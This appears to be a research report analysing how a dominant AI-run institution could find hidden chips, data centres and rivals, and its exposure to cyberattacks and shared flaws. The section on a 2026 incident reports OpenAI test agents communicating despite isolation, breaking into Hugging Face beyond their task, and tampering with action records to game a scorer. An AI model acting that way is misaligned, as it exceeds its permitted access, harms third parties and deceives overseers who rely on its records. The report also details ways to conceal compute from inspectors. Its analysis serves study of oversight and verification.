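A dominant institution could also make stolen chips useless. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a digital permit. Rival states would worry that such a lock contained a hidden means of spying or sabotage, and much of their report concerns ways to reassure those states. A dominant institution could simply order manufacturers to install the lock, though chips made before the order took effect would not have it. The lock might also be broken. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification, and Baker and colleagues consider the protections on current AI chips unlikely to be robust. A rival with capable AI and one stolen chip could study the lock for as long as it liked.

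### Chips that already exist

If the institution tracked new chips perfectly, it would have to search for hidden ones only once, when it took control. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the research organisation Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but it had identified facilities housing only 15% of the total, or about three million. The untraced 4.5 million consisted of 1.1 million that Epoch attributed to China as a whole and 3.4 million with other owners, some small companies and some unknown.

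The "chips" in these figures appear to be H100-equivalents, the unit *AI Chip Owners*, from Epoch AI, uses to measure capacity. One newer chip can count as two or more H100-equivalents, so there would be fewer physical chips to find.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that Epoch's database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity by 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, so the earlier 15% was not the limit of what a search could find. Nor does that figure show that owners can hide the other 85%, because Epoch set out to catalogue large sites using public sources, and most of the remaining capacity belonged to known companies that had no particular reason to hide it. However, the new range is wide, and investigators who are unsure how many chips exist cannot be sure how many are missing. Epoch's estimate for China also leaves out smuggled chips, which an inspector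 would most want to count.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the untraced capacity, leaving roughly a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 each, or 1,000 sites of 1,000. A dominant institution could reduce the number by seizing the manufacturers' sales records and requiring every buyer to present its chips. The first part of the count would go quickly, since five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The main concern would be chips whose buyers had prepared false records before the institution took over.

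A hidden stock of chips poses a problem similar to old enriched uranium, but it loses its value faster. Uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years, while chips break down, and a rival could not replace them under perfect tracking. An institution that survived its first decade or two would have much less to fear from chips hidden before it began. In the meantime, better software could let the surviving chips do more.

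### What a data centre looks like from outside

Large AI data centres are hard to mistake for anything else. Epoch looks for three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Its researchers found one site knowing only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it from an Amazon site they had studied in Indiana.

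Analysts can also estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment, because computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit for the building listed almost exactly the same capacity. The estimate can be badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

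Thermal images can add evidence that a site is operating. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin-mining centre in Texas. But the site was one of the largest data centres in the United States, and its owner was not trying to hide it.

Even some large sites lack the usual features. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly, but a rival that cared more about secrecy than cost could space its chips further apart.

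Many of Epoch's best clues come from building permits, air-quality permits, news reports and company announcements. A rival would not willingly supply any of these. A dominant institution could do better by comparing satellite images with its own records of who had permission to build. Any building site without a permit would then be suspicious, whether or not it looked like a data centre, so a rival would be better off moving into an existing building.

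### Why detection gets harder below ten megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that sites become harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need about 10 megawatts. That much hardware can fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs a large cooling plant. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of those at or below that size, so an array of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with a tenth of that computing capacity no longer needs the towers and begins to look like many others.

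| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling visible outside | Where similar equipment or power use is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Big industrial sites, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

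The smallest site in the table fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Aircraft and drones could photograph it more clearly than satellites can, but this would not help much because the visible equipment would look like an ordinary air-conditioning unit.

The main experimental evidence for the 10-megawatt figure comes from a classifier by the AI researcher Joshua Clymer that detects data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one of the smallest was a university's computer cluster.

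Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails. A classifier that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. None of the four sites was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results also do not show where in that range the classifier stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites it found or how often it mistook other buildings for data centres. They acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Their comparison of cooling equipment gives a better reason to expect detection to decline for smaller sites, because it explains why any search of building exteriors would have the same difficulty.

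Electricity records have a similar weakness. An AI data centre uses power steadily day and night, unlike most shops and offices. A steady load of 10 megawatts is large enough for an electricity company to notice, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have such loads too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The estimate covers only buildings that someone has identified as data centres.

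A dominant institution could manage to inspect 30,000 sites, which would be an enormous number for treaty inspectors. If 1,000 teams of AI inspectors each visited one site a day, they would finish in a month. The institution could then inspect every hospital, supermarket and factory with suspicious electricity use. However, it would have to search a very large number of innocent buildings, and a rival could move its container by lorry to a building that the inspectors had already checked.

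### Sites built to stay hidden

The estimates so far assume that nobody has disguised the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. This range is based on judgement rather than testing, and they call the subject under-investigated.

A rival could generate its own electricity to stay out of the utility's records, but it would then need fuel. A 10-megawatt diesel plant would burn roughly 60,000 litres a day, or about two tanker loads, which an institution that monitored fuel sales could trace. A one-megawatt plant would need a tanker only every five or six days, which might pass for deliveries to a farm or a quarry. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state might use naval reactors, many of which produce tens of megawatts or more, but a dominant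 institution would presumably have taken those away from its rivals.

Other sensors would help mainly after the institution had a suspected site to check. Koopmanschap and Barten describe instruments that detect vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but someone has to place the instruments near the site, and a careful owner could dampen the vibrations. Monitoring internet traffic would be even less useful, because the heaviest traffic in AI training stays inside the building and the owner could disconnect the computers from the internet.

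### Under the sea

The sea would hide a data centre from view and provide free cooling. Between 2018 and 2020, Microsoft openly ran 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder on the seabed off Orkney. The Chinese company Highlander now operates underwater data centres commercially. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a frontier model underwater and whether others would notice.

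A modelled underwater training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would use 150 to 200 megawatts and need 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over 1.7 to nine hectares of seabed at a depth of about 35 metres. Power and cooling would be manageable. Repairs would be the main obstacle, because technicians have to clean and reconnect cables by hand. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. An underwater site would need either a lot of spare equipment or very difficult maintenance.

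Teague and colleagues then compare thermal, acoustic, optical and radar detection. To escape thermal detection, the site would have to keep its warming of the surface below about 0.3 °C, which natural variation would hide. The warming depends on how quickly the current carries the heat away. The slowest current that would suffice is

*v* = *P* / (*C* × Δ*T* × *w* × *d*)

where *P* is the heat released, *C* the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree, Δ*T* the permitted warming, *w* the width of the site and *d* the depth of water that mixes. With 200 megawatts, a site 100 metres wide and 10 metres of mixing, the answer is 0.17 metres per second. Open coastal currents are usually well above that. In a calm lake, by contrast, a 150-megawatt site could warm the water by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when less of it mixes.

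Listening would work somewhat better. Electrical transformers hum at a steady 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a suitable sensor could detect the site from about five to 20 kilometres away. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would probably need an underwater drone with sonar to confirm the source. Treaty inspectors would also have trouble getting close enough, because a country's territorial waters extend about 22 kilometres from its coast, but a dominant institution could put microphones and drones wherever it liked.

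Optical and radar satellites cannot detect the underwater pods in operation, but they can monitor the shipyards and vessels needed to install them. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that inspectors would be much more likely to discover the site during construction or maintenance than during normal operation. They think cheating with an underwater site is possible but much harder than with an underground site or a disguised industrial building, where repairs are easier and deliveries attract less attention.

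Their conclusion applies to a very large training run. A rival running a stolen model on 1,000 chips might need only one pod, which would give off about a hundredth of the heat and could use a much smaller power cable. If its chips failed as often as Meta's, it would have an interruption about every two days. Each interruption might affect only a few of its AI workers, whereas a failure during training can halt the whole run. An underwater site would therefore be more practical for a small group running an old model than for a state training a frontier one, although the group could probably hide the same computers more cheaply in a basement.

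### Staff and informants

People may reveal a site that looks ordinary from outside. Baker and colleagues list whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work among their six main verification methods, partly because training a leading model has involved so many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 to Llama 3, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. Construction workers, suppliers and repair staff would add to those numbers.

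*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests ways to encourage insiders to talk. An American programme pays people who report financial crime 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the informant's family. Investigators could also pose as buyers of computing time or as recruiters for a secret project. A dominant institution could not offer asylum in a foreign country, but it could offer protection everywhere, and its AIs could run many undercover operations at once.

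As in biology, this method works less well when AI replaces staff. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, but recognise that humans could remove this behaviour. A group running a stolen model would have a strong motive to remove it, and might then need only a few people to install the machines and replace broken parts.

### Combining several methods

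Since every method can miss a site, inspectors would use several. Suppose each of three methods has a 50% chance of finding a hidden site. If the chances are independent, the probability that all three miss it is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

so together they find it 87.5% of the time. With seven such methods, a site would escape less than 1% of the time.

The methods together miss more sites if they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose half of all hidden sites are careless and half are careful, and each method finds 90% of the careless ones but only 10% of the careful ones. Each method still finds 50% of sites overall. Together, though, the three methods miss 0.1% of the careless sites and 72.9% of the careful ones, or 36.5% of the total, nearly three times as many as before. A rival that knew how the inspectors worked would make sure its site was one of the careful ones.

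Small sites create a blind spot of this kind. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent, which is true against some disguises, since a data centre that looks like a warehouse may still use far more electricity than a warehouse would. But a small site uses little electricity and so gives off little heat, which makes it harder to find by either method. Chip records and informants would add more because they do not depend on heat, though they too become less effective as a site shrinks, since fewer chips are missing and fewer people know about it.

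A rival can also choose which rule to break. Baker and colleagues observe that a verification system's chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly its chance of catching the kind it detects least well. If inspectors would catch 99% of those who misused registered computers but only 40% of those who used hidden ones, a sensible rival would hide its computers and be caught about 40% of the time. Spending more on inspecting registered computers would do almost nothing to improve those odds.

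A rival could also split a project among smaller sites, but this would give inspectors more chances to find one. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s that a state divides among 20 sites of 5,000, each using about six megawatts. This might raise the cost by 30%, which they think a state would accept. But if each site had an independent 10% chance of discovery, inspectors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. To keep the overall risk at 10%, the state would have to cut the risk at each site to about 0.5%. It might manage this if all 20 used the same excellent disguise, but then one discovery could show inspectors how to recognise the other 19.

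### A shrinking target

The computing and electricity that a rival needs may fall over time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year, and that each year's new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per unit of electricity. If both trends continued, a training run that needs 100 megawatts today would need about 0.9 megawatts in three years, and a site of that size could pass for a hotel.

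Tracking chips would remove part of this gain, because a rival with only old chips could not benefit from more efficient new ones. Better algorithms alone would still reduce the 100 megawatts to about 3.7, which is below the level at which Clymer's classifier worked. These rates date from 2024 or earlier and may have changed since. They also apply to reaching a fixed level of ability, so an institution with far more computers could use the same algorithms to stay ahead.

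The institution could try to stop AI algorithms from improving by banning the research. Scher cites Barnett's finding that researchers developed around half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, so a secret laboratory would need more computers to learn which of its ideas still worked.

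A ban might still slow progress greatly. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 5% and progress slowed in proportion, computing needs would take about 42 years to fall tenfold, instead of about two. That assumption favours the institution, because prison sentences would not deter 1,000 AI researchers at a hidden site, and their discoveries could make the next hidden site smaller.

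How easily the institution could see a rival's build-up depends on what the rival is building. A group that wanted to resist the institution by force would still need factories, weapons, and people or machines to use them, even if it took few computers to produce the designs. The institution might therefore notice the army even if it missed the planning. It would also have vastly more AI workers than the rival. If it controlled all 20.2 million H100-equivalents, it would have about 20,000 times the computing capacity of a 1,000-chip site, and could use some of it to work out what such a rival might try.

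A group planning a destructive attack might never reach a more visible stage. It would need a laboratory as well as computers to engineer a pathogen, but both could be small, and it might need only computers to attack the institution's software. Satellites and electricity meters would then offer little protection, and the institution would depend on having counted the chips correctly at the start or on watching the people who could use them.

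## Cyberattacks and flaws shared by every copy

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about whether an institution could prevent its own destruction. They suggest that some hacks might cause worldwide problems when power is highly centralised but not when it is more spread out.

Suppose 100 governments each run an army on their own software. An intruder who takes over one command network controls one army, and the other 99 can fight back. If a single institution commands every army through one network, an intruder who takes over that network might control them all.

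Finnveden and colleagues compare computer viruses to engineered pandemics. They argue that the institution could stop anyone from building them, and could make accidental ones very unlikely by correcting copying errors and often resetting its AI systems. But a cyber build-up leaves almost no physical trace apart from the computers themselves, because writing malicious code requires no reactor or laboratory and the finished weapon fits on a memory stick.

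### What identical copies have in common

Exact copies of an AI share its weaknesses as well as its loyalty. If a sequence of inputs confuses one AI system, it will probably confuse every other system with the same weights. A rival that stole one copy could test attacks on it in private until one worked, and the institution would learn nothing from the failures.

Stable alignment does not rule out a successful cyberattack, because an attacker could deceive a loyal system, or take over the computer it runs on and replace the system. The systems may also share an operating system, network equipment and cryptography (the mathematical methods that keep messages secret and show who sent them).

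Cryptography would be especially important to an army of loyal machines, which would need it to verify their orders. A digital signature lets the receiver check that a message came from the claimed sender. If a rival learned to forge the institution's signature, the machines might obey the rival out of loyalty to the institution. An AI general ordered to bomb the capital could call to ask why, as a human general might, but the rival could answer the call if it relied on the same broken cryptography.

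### One faulty update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting intruders. The company corrected the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of them ran critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some ports and factories briefly shut down.

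The mistake was that one part of the program expected 21 pieces of information and another supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch got through several layers of testing. The tests accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to read it, and the tool that checked new updates was also designed as if all 21 would be supplied. More tests of the same kind would not have caught the mismatch. CrowdStrike also sent the update to all its customers at once. A staged release would probably have revealed the fault on a small number of machines.

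Most organisations recovered quickly. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned the internet services of 2,232 American hospitals and detected disruption at 759. Of the services whose recovery they timed, 58% were back within six hours and 8% were out for more than 48 hours. The researchers scanned from outside the hospitals, so they could not see how well staff coped. By 29 July, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again.

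However, someone had to repair each affected machine directly. A fully automated institution might have nobody to send if its repair robots ran the software that had crashed. It would need repair crews, human or robotic, that didn't depend on that software. Computers running Linux or macOS escaped the fault, as did Windows machines that were offline during those 78 minutes. This supports keeping backups that run different software and stay offline.

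A deliberate attack could have done far more damage. CrowdStrike told its customers how to recover, while an enemy might have erased their data and then attacked the repair crews. But an enemy would first have had to break into CrowdStrike's distribution system.

### Agents that worked together unnoticed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

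According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw early signs of this behaviour in late May, when agents were exchanging messages, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. The attack on Hugging Face was under way by 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected the two the next day.

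The case shows that an owner can miss large-scale coordination among its own systems, even when those systems make little effort to hide it from people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did tamper with some records of their actions, but mainly to fool the scorer. Agents trying to escape human notice might have stayed hidden longer. The case does not show that loyal AI would behave as these agents did, because they were not stably aligned and OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards.

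The agents' mistakes were also far from independent. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved, so many agents faced the same obstacle. The agents also adopted goals from one another, and some joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. This is a problem for Finnveden and colleagues' proposal to take majority votes among AI systems, because a vote adds little protection if the voters can persuade one another beforehand.

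According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other such incidents across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI.

### Flaws in the mathematics

Writing each program independently protects against a shared programming mistake, but not against a flaw in the mathematics they all use. Three sets of results from 2026 show that AI can now find such flaws.

HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better attack in about 60 hours, guided by one researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor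 of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody had yet put HAWK into use. Its designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The attack cost about $100,000 in model use. Suppose all of that money went on AI chips at $2 an hour. It would buy 50,000 chip-hours, which a rival with 100 chips could supply in about three weeks. Inspectors would be unlikely to spot such a small site from outside. But the rival would also need a model as capable as Anthropic's, which would be much harder to get than the chips.

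In November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some of the new quantum-resistant standards rely on lattice problems being hard to solve. Kelley (2026) points out in *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the papers do not show that those standards are broken.

The third set of findings affects systems already in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they are as old as the methods. The companies consider the flaws no immediate threat to the public, and the new American quantum-resistant standards are not affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the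 internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used methods.

Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the American government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. This gives everyone else time to change their systems, but only until someone less responsible makes the same discovery. An institution that controlled all the most capable AI could keep such a secret for longer. But it could not easily tell whether a hidden rival had found the same weakness, because a rival planning to use it would also keep it secret.

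Replacing the cryptography would not protect messages that a rival had already copied. The US National Security Agency warned in December that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A dominant institution's old messages might reveal which computing centres hold its backups, and moving a computing centre is much harder than replacing encryption.

### Finding the flaws first

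The institution's best defense would be to search its own systems for flaws and repair them before anyone else found them. It would have far more computing power than any rival, so it could search sooner and on a larger scale. If it missed a flaw, it could recover from backups that ran different software and had no connection to the network.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a way to test the first part of this reply. They model a contest to find zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. If a system has *N* flaws, and the attacker and defender put in enough effort to find *A* and *D* of them, the attacker can expect to hold

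min(*A*, *N*) × (*N* − min(*D*, *N*)) / *N*

zero-days. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds ten, the attacker can expect nine zero-days, because the defender will probably have found only one of the same flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. At 90 each, the number falls back to nine, and at 100 it reaches zero. Greater effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

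A dominant institution could put far more effort into finding flaws than its rival. If a system had 100 flaws, and the institution found 99 and the rival ten, the rival would have a one-in-ten chance of holding the flaw the institution had missed. But a large advantage is not enough if most flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose a system had 10,000 flaws, and the institution found 1,000 and the rival ten. The institution would have found 100 times as many, but about nine of the rival's ten would still be zero-days.

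The model assumes that each side finds flaws independently of the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they think automated tools might make this more likely. A rival running a stolen copy of the institution's AI would probably find many of the flaws the institution had already found. A rival with a differently trained AI might be more dangerous, even if that AI was no more capable.

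The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. An institution that kept writing software would have to find flaws faster than it introduced them. Stagnation would let a fast-growing rival catch up economically, but it would help here, because each repair would bring the institution closer to having no flaws left.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in ground warfare, which could help a breakaway region. Attackers can crowd only so many troops into one place before they get in one another's way. If attackers need twice the defenders' strength at some point to break through, then in the model a region that can hold its whole border at half the maximum useful density can stop an army of any size. The model omits reinforcements during battle, and the institution could also attack from the air. Still, the model suggests that a region might need only enough troops to cover its border,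 however large the institution's army was.

### Repairing flaws without spreading new ones

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but the defender still has to repair it. If the institution had found 99 of 100 flaws but repaired only 66, a rival that had found ten could expect three or four of them to still work.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Anthropic reports that language models discover so many software bugs that people struggle to sort, check and fix them. Mythos Preview needed a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Anthropic and OpenAI have strong reasons to fix the weaknesses they found quickly, but they expect to finish changing their own systems only in the first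 half of 2027, with the critical ones done earlier.

Defenders are also gaining from AI. In August 2026, more than 100 companies wrote in an open letter on cyber defence that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They also warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter is weak evidence about whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, because these are companies' expectations and some of the signatories sell the AI models in question.

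A dominant institution could remove much of the human delay by having loyal AI write and check the repairs and ordering every site to install them. But installing them everywhere at once would recreate the conditions of the CrowdStrike outage, which began with an update meant to catch newly observed attack methods. A staged release would limit the damage from a faulty repair but leave some sites exposed for longer. If the institution repaired a tenth of its sites each day, the last tenth would be repaired nine days after the first. During that time, a rival that obtained the repaired software could compare it with the old version and identify the flaw.

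Cryptography raises the same difficulty. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes agility, the ability to change algorithms quickly, as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any single algorithm. But a system that lets the institution quickly change the algorithms at every site would let an intruder do the same. The institution could require several separately designed systems to approve each change, though this would slow repairs.

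### Backups that an attacker cannot reach

A disconnected backup is safe from an attack over the network. However, it may contain the flaw that the attacker used, especially if the flaw dates back to the system's underlying mathematics. If the institution restored the backup and reconnected it without repairing the flaw, the attacker could use the flaw again. The institution would need to run the backup in isolation until it had found and repaired the flaw, and govern some other way in the meantime.

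Using a variety of cryptographic methods could also stop offering protection. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks this is an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already choosing new ones. He makes an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

Even then, the institution could protect orders sent between its most important sites. If two sites share a random key the same length as their message and use it only once, no amount of computing can reveal the message to someone without the key. Similar methods can show that a message is genuine. Strangers on the internet cannot easily exchange such keys in advance, but an institution with loyal couriers could deliver them by hand. These methods would not protect the computers at either end.

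### Incidents in a divided world

All these events happened in a world with many governments and companies, which limited some of the damage. The CrowdStrike update affected so few Windows machines because most owners did not use Falcon. Nobody had planned this variety, but a single government would have to choose it and keep paying for it, even though a common system would visibly save money every year and variety would help only in an emergency.

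Having separate organizations also helped expose the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face, a separate company from OpenAI, disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. If the testers and the victim had answered to a single institution, investigators might have put the clues together within hours, or the two groups might have relied on the same monitoring system and missed the attack. HAWK was also open to public examination, so researchers outside its design team could look for flaws. An institution that banned everyone else from using advanced AI would lose such outside critics. It could have its own AI systems play the attacker, but they might share the designers' blind spots.

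However, rival states do not necessarily use different technology. They already use many of the same operating systems and cryptographic methods, and a single institution with the authority to set standards could make its systems more varied than today's.

None of these cases was an attempt to bring down a government. CrowdStrike made a mistake, the OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test, and the researchers who found the cryptographic weaknesses reported them. The cases therefore show that a shared flaw can do at least this much damage, but not how much a deliberate attack could do. The lack of a worldwide cyber catastrophe so far is not very reassuring either, because the states that could attempt one depend on the networks they would damage and would risk retaliation. Rebels who were hidden from the institution and prepared to live without its networks would have less reason to hold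 back.

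## How much surveillance of people would be needed, and at what cost

Inspectors who look for reactors, chip shipments and large data centres could easily miss a few people with a small laboratory or a stolen AI model. To catch them, a dominant institution might have to watch individuals. Bostrom made the best-known argument that survival could require this, though he was concerned with civilisation in general rather than one ruler's security.

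### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than careful policy.

In his thought experiment "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. The story begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard could not have explained the danger to other physicists without spreading the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. The government could have confiscated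 glass, but broken pieces would have lain around for years. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under strict surveillance.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no global authority can reliably settle the most dangerous conflicts between states, and people have a wide variety of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

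A few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 in a world of 8 billion. How much damage they do depends on how easy destruction is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort could produce a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

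An automated institution that cared only about its own survival would need to watch individuals closely only if a small group could destroy all its backups. An institution that also wanted to protect its people would face Bostrom's full problem.

### Preventive policing and the freedom tag

Bostrom considers several milder remedies and finds that none works in general. Secrecy fails if somebody else makes the same discovery, control of materials fails if everybody already has them, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Even halving the "apocalyptic residual", the group of people willing to carry out such an attack, would cut the risk by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. For example, if the number required could be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely, reducing the willing attackers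 from 10,000 to 5,000 would lower the chance of devastation only from 100% to about 92%.

That leaves preventive policing, monitoring people closely enough to stop destructive acts before they happen. In Bostrom's illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones covering every direction. AI interprets the video and sound in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors cover the area. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people check that the officers do not abuse their access. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

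The tag would help the authorities find hidden computers that other methods miss. A group that ran a stolen AI on a disconnected computer might escape satellites and electricity meters, but it would have to hide the computer from the cameras its members wore around their necks. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could see whatever people typed and read. Watching people would reveal much less once a hidden AI had robots to work for it, because machines would not wear tags.

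Bostrom does not recommend the tag as a policy. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It describes what a general defence would require if the hypothesis were true, says almost nothing about the harms, and gives no overall verdict. But Bostrom does count the hypothesis as a reason to build the capacity. A dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, and a reliable monitoring system would take years to build, so he considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused.

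His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns. An uprising against a world ruler might have wide support, so the argument would not justify suppressing it, although the same cameras would make that possible.

### What a watcher costs

Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people the bill would be about $1.1 trillion. *AGI and Lock-in* prices something more ambitious, a human-level AI for every person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which Finnveden and colleagues think probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. Running them all year would cost

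$10 × 24 × 365 = $87,600

for each person watched. Watching everyone would cost about $700 trillion, several times the output of the world economy.

The price per person is about 626 times Bostrom's affordable level. Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. If *g* is the gap and *r* is the factor by which prices fall in a decade, the number of years needed to close the gap is

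*t* = 10 × log(*g*) / log(*r*)

This gives about 11 years at the fastest rate and 36 at the slowest, so a human-level watcher would become affordable by Bostrom's standard between 2033 and 2058.

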